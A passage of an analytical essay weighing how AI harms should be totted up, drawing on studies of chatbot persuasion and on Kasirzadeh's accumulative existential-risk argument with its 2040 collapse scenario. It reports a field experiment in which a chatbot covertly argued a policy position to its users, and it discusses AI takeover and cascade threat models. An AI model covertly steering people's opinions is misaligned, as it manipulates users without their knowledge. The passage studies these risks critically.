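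At its average pace, the covert chatbot would take about 85 weeks to persuade people as much as one open conversation did. A budget that counted conversations or weeks of use would rank the two treatments in the wrong order. It could stop the nearly harmless chatbot after a few days and allow the far more persuasive conversation.

However, the experiment does not show how the effect changes with dose, because the treatments differed in both openness and concentration. The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up naturally, so eight weeks of use may have included little persuasion, while the open conversation was entirely about the policy. The open conversation also came at the end, so people had less time to forget it.

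Forgetting probably explains only a small part of the gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 percent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect steadily shrinks to 40 percent of its size each month, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would still have nearly half of their combined effect at the end. Forgetting would then account for a factor of about two, but the measured gap is more than tenfold.

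Openness about the AI's purpose may not explain much either. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI tried to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Warning participants that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, but removing facts and reasoned counterarguments made the conversations less effective. This suggests that the covert chatbot had little influence because it presented little evidence, not because it hid its purpose, although belief in a conspiracy theory may not change in the same way as an opinion on economic policy.

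Counting facts may not measure exposure much better than counting messages, because later facts in a conversation apparently add much less than the first. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems had an advantage largely because they could supply more information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. But in one version of the conspiracy experiment, the AI made about a third fewer claims per conversation (17.7 instead of 26.2) with no detectable loss of effect.

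In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, conversations with an AI model were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. A budget that counted both equally would understate the effect of conversations.

Even a 1-point effect could matter if the same chatbot pushed millions of people in the same direction. Voting has a threshold, so a 1-point shift away from the leading side would reverse a result of 50.5 to 49.5 percent but would not change the winner at 60 to 40, even though the total influence on voters would be the same. Velez and colleagues nevertheless conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

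### Many small harms and a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that society as a whole could have a threshold. Discussions of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) usually concern a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. She proposes an accumulative path in which many smaller harms gradually weaken institutions, until a shock they could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse.

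Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has damaged public debate, surveillance has reduced trust in governments, automation has caused mass unemployment, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people do not believe their governments, countries are too divided to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

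In budget terms, this combines a threshold in the running total with synergy. A blackout and distrust of the authorities are each more dangerous when they occur together. A single total of AI harms would need fixed weights for distrust, unemployment and insecure devices, but in this story the weight of each depends on the others.

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly disruption spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel quickly, but it did not cause a permanent collapse, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible.

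Another objection is that nobody can track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing their data. This advice is reasonable, but it implies that the monitoring does not yet exist. She leaves the value of any threshold to later research, and notes that researchers still have to develop models of the feedbacks and check them against historical data.

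The best evidence for her argument comes from research she cites on other systems. In power networks, one failure can overload other parts, and in financial markets, a small error can set off a chain of automated trades. The sepsis teams are a small AI example of parts that seem acceptable separately but do harm together. None of this shows that AI is wearing down institutions or that institutions are close to a threshold.

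Some evidence counts against the manipulation part of the story. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI systems persuade people very effectively in studies but that no comparable effect has appeared in the real world. This is not conclusive, because successful covert influence would be hard to notice. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers knew who had received the covert arguments. But it measured one policy opinion over eight weeks, whereas Kasirzadeh is concerned with trust in institutions over many years.

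How quickly institutions recover also affects whether a lifetime total is the right measure. Suppose they repair a fifth of the existing damage each year and collapse when it reaches 50 units. If they take on 5 units of new damage a year, the unrepaired damage levels off at 25, and they survive even after 20 years and 100 units in total. At 15 units a year, the unrepaired damage passes 50 in the fifth year, after only 75 units in total. A low enough yearly cap would prevent this collapse, while a lifetime cap of 80 units would allow it and would also forbid the slower damage that the institutions can survive.

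Kasirzadeh expects the capacity for repair to decline as harms accumulate, which would make slow damage more dangerous. If the share of accumulated damage repaired each year fell from 20 to 8 percent, even 5 units of new damage a year would eventually take the total past 50 units.
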